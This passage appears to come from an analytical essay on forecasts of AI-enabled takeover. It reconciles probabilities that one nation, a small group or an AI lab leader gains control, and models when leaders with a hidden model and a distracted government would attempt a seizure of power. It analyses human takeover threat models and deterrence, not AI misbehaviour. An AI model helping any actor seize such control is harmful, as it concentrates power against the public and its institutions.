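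All of these numbers are largely guesses. The 23 percent mixes gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and its ranges are wide. The RAND simulations can't be used to check these numbers, because their results aren't estimates of real odds.

### Why the figures don't line up

The table gives a 17 percent chance that one nation dominates and a 23 percent chance that a small group does, but these figures rest on different assumptions. The 23 percent roughly assumes that there is no catastrophe, while the 17 percent does not. The second forecaster's outcomes without a catastrophe add up to 42 percent, and one nation dominates in 40 percent of those. On roughly the same assumption, the chances are therefore 40 percent for one nation and 23 percent for a small group, which reverses the order in the table.

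Solving alignment is only roughly the same condition as avoiding catastrophe. People could solve alignment and then destroy themselves in a war, or they could avoid catastrophe with AI that is only partly aligned.

The forecasts also differ in who counts as the controller. If the United States dominated the world but kept its courts and elections, one nation would be in control, but probably not fewer than 25 people. Rule by thirty people would also fall outside the 23 percent, so the other 77 percent is not the chance of a shared outcome.

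Control can also be hard to recognize. In an interview with Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, 80,000 Hours describes a future in which Americans keep voting and get richer, and the candidate who offers the most generous benefits wins. Meanwhile, without any coup, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether this is a takeover by a handful of people or a democracy with serious problems.

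The probabilities also depend on the time horizon. The second forecaster counts power as shared only if no nation holds a decisive advantage until at least the end of this century. A forecast for 2035 would give a higher probability for the same expected future, because a balance of power that collapsed in 2060 would still count. The same forecaster also includes a case in which a state gains a decisive advantage and voluntarily gives it up, which is a good outcome but doesn't result from fear of punishment.

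### The odds a lab leader would weigh

With the starting numbers used earlier, an attempt at control is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 14 percent. The 8 percent combined probability of routes with only a company leader doesn't show that lab leaders will hold back, because it is not the chance that an attempt would succeed.

Suppose there are 100 possible futures, each with one lab leader who could attempt a takeover. In 20 of them, the leader's model is well hidden, the government is distracted, and an attempt would have a 40 percent chance of success. In the other 80, the government is watching closely, and the chance is 5 percent. Each leader knows their own odds and will try only if the chance of success is at least 14 percent, so the prospect of punishment deters the 80 but not the 20. Eight of the 20 succeed. A forecaster who understood all this would correctly put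 the chance of a takeover by a company leader at 8 percent, although none of the 100 leaders faces those odds.

Quite different worlds can produce the same 8 percent:

| Chance that a company leader tries | Average chance of success that gives 8% overall |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 80% | 10% |

In the first row, almost no one tries, perhaps from decency, but the few who do usually succeed. In the last row, most leaders try despite bad odds, because they are overconfident or value power much more than initially assumed. Harsher punishment might help in the last row if the leaders took it seriously. It would help less in the first row, because someone with an 80 percent chance of success would seldom face it.

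Average success rates are also a poor guide to the chances of leaders who held back, because leaders with good odds are more likely to try. If all 100 leaders in the example made an attempt, the 80 cautious ones would add four successes, and the average success rate would fall from 40 percent to 12 percent.

The 8 percent figure is low, according to nonplus, because a company must get past its own government. A government could keep the probability low in two ways. It might notice a company early and limit its power, so that few leaders reach the point where an attempt makes sense, or it might defeat most of the attempts that leaders make. Only the second would give a leader with a hidden model and an unsuspecting government reason to expect failure.

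The forecast about nations does separate the two chances, giving 17 percent for one nation dominating and 25 percent for an attempt succeeding. A leading project deciding whether to try would look at the second figure. In that forecast, failure means a catastrophe, probably for the leading project too, which is worse than any fine or prison sentence. The forecaster still expects most leading projects to try despite that danger.

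The calculation omits attempts that fail and leave the world intact, although one of the forecaster's own stories describes such an attempt. A state secretly tries to gain a decisive advantage, the other nuclear powers find out, and their threats force it to join a multinational project. This would be an example of successful later punishment, and forecasters could estimate the probability of this outcome separately.

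The 8 percent leaves out some of a lab leader's options. For example, the leader could help a president take power. This is part of one of the two largest routes in the nonplus estimate, which counts it as involving a head of government. The lab leader would have to share power and might later be purged, as Stalin's allies were, but the government that was supposed to stop the company would be on its side.
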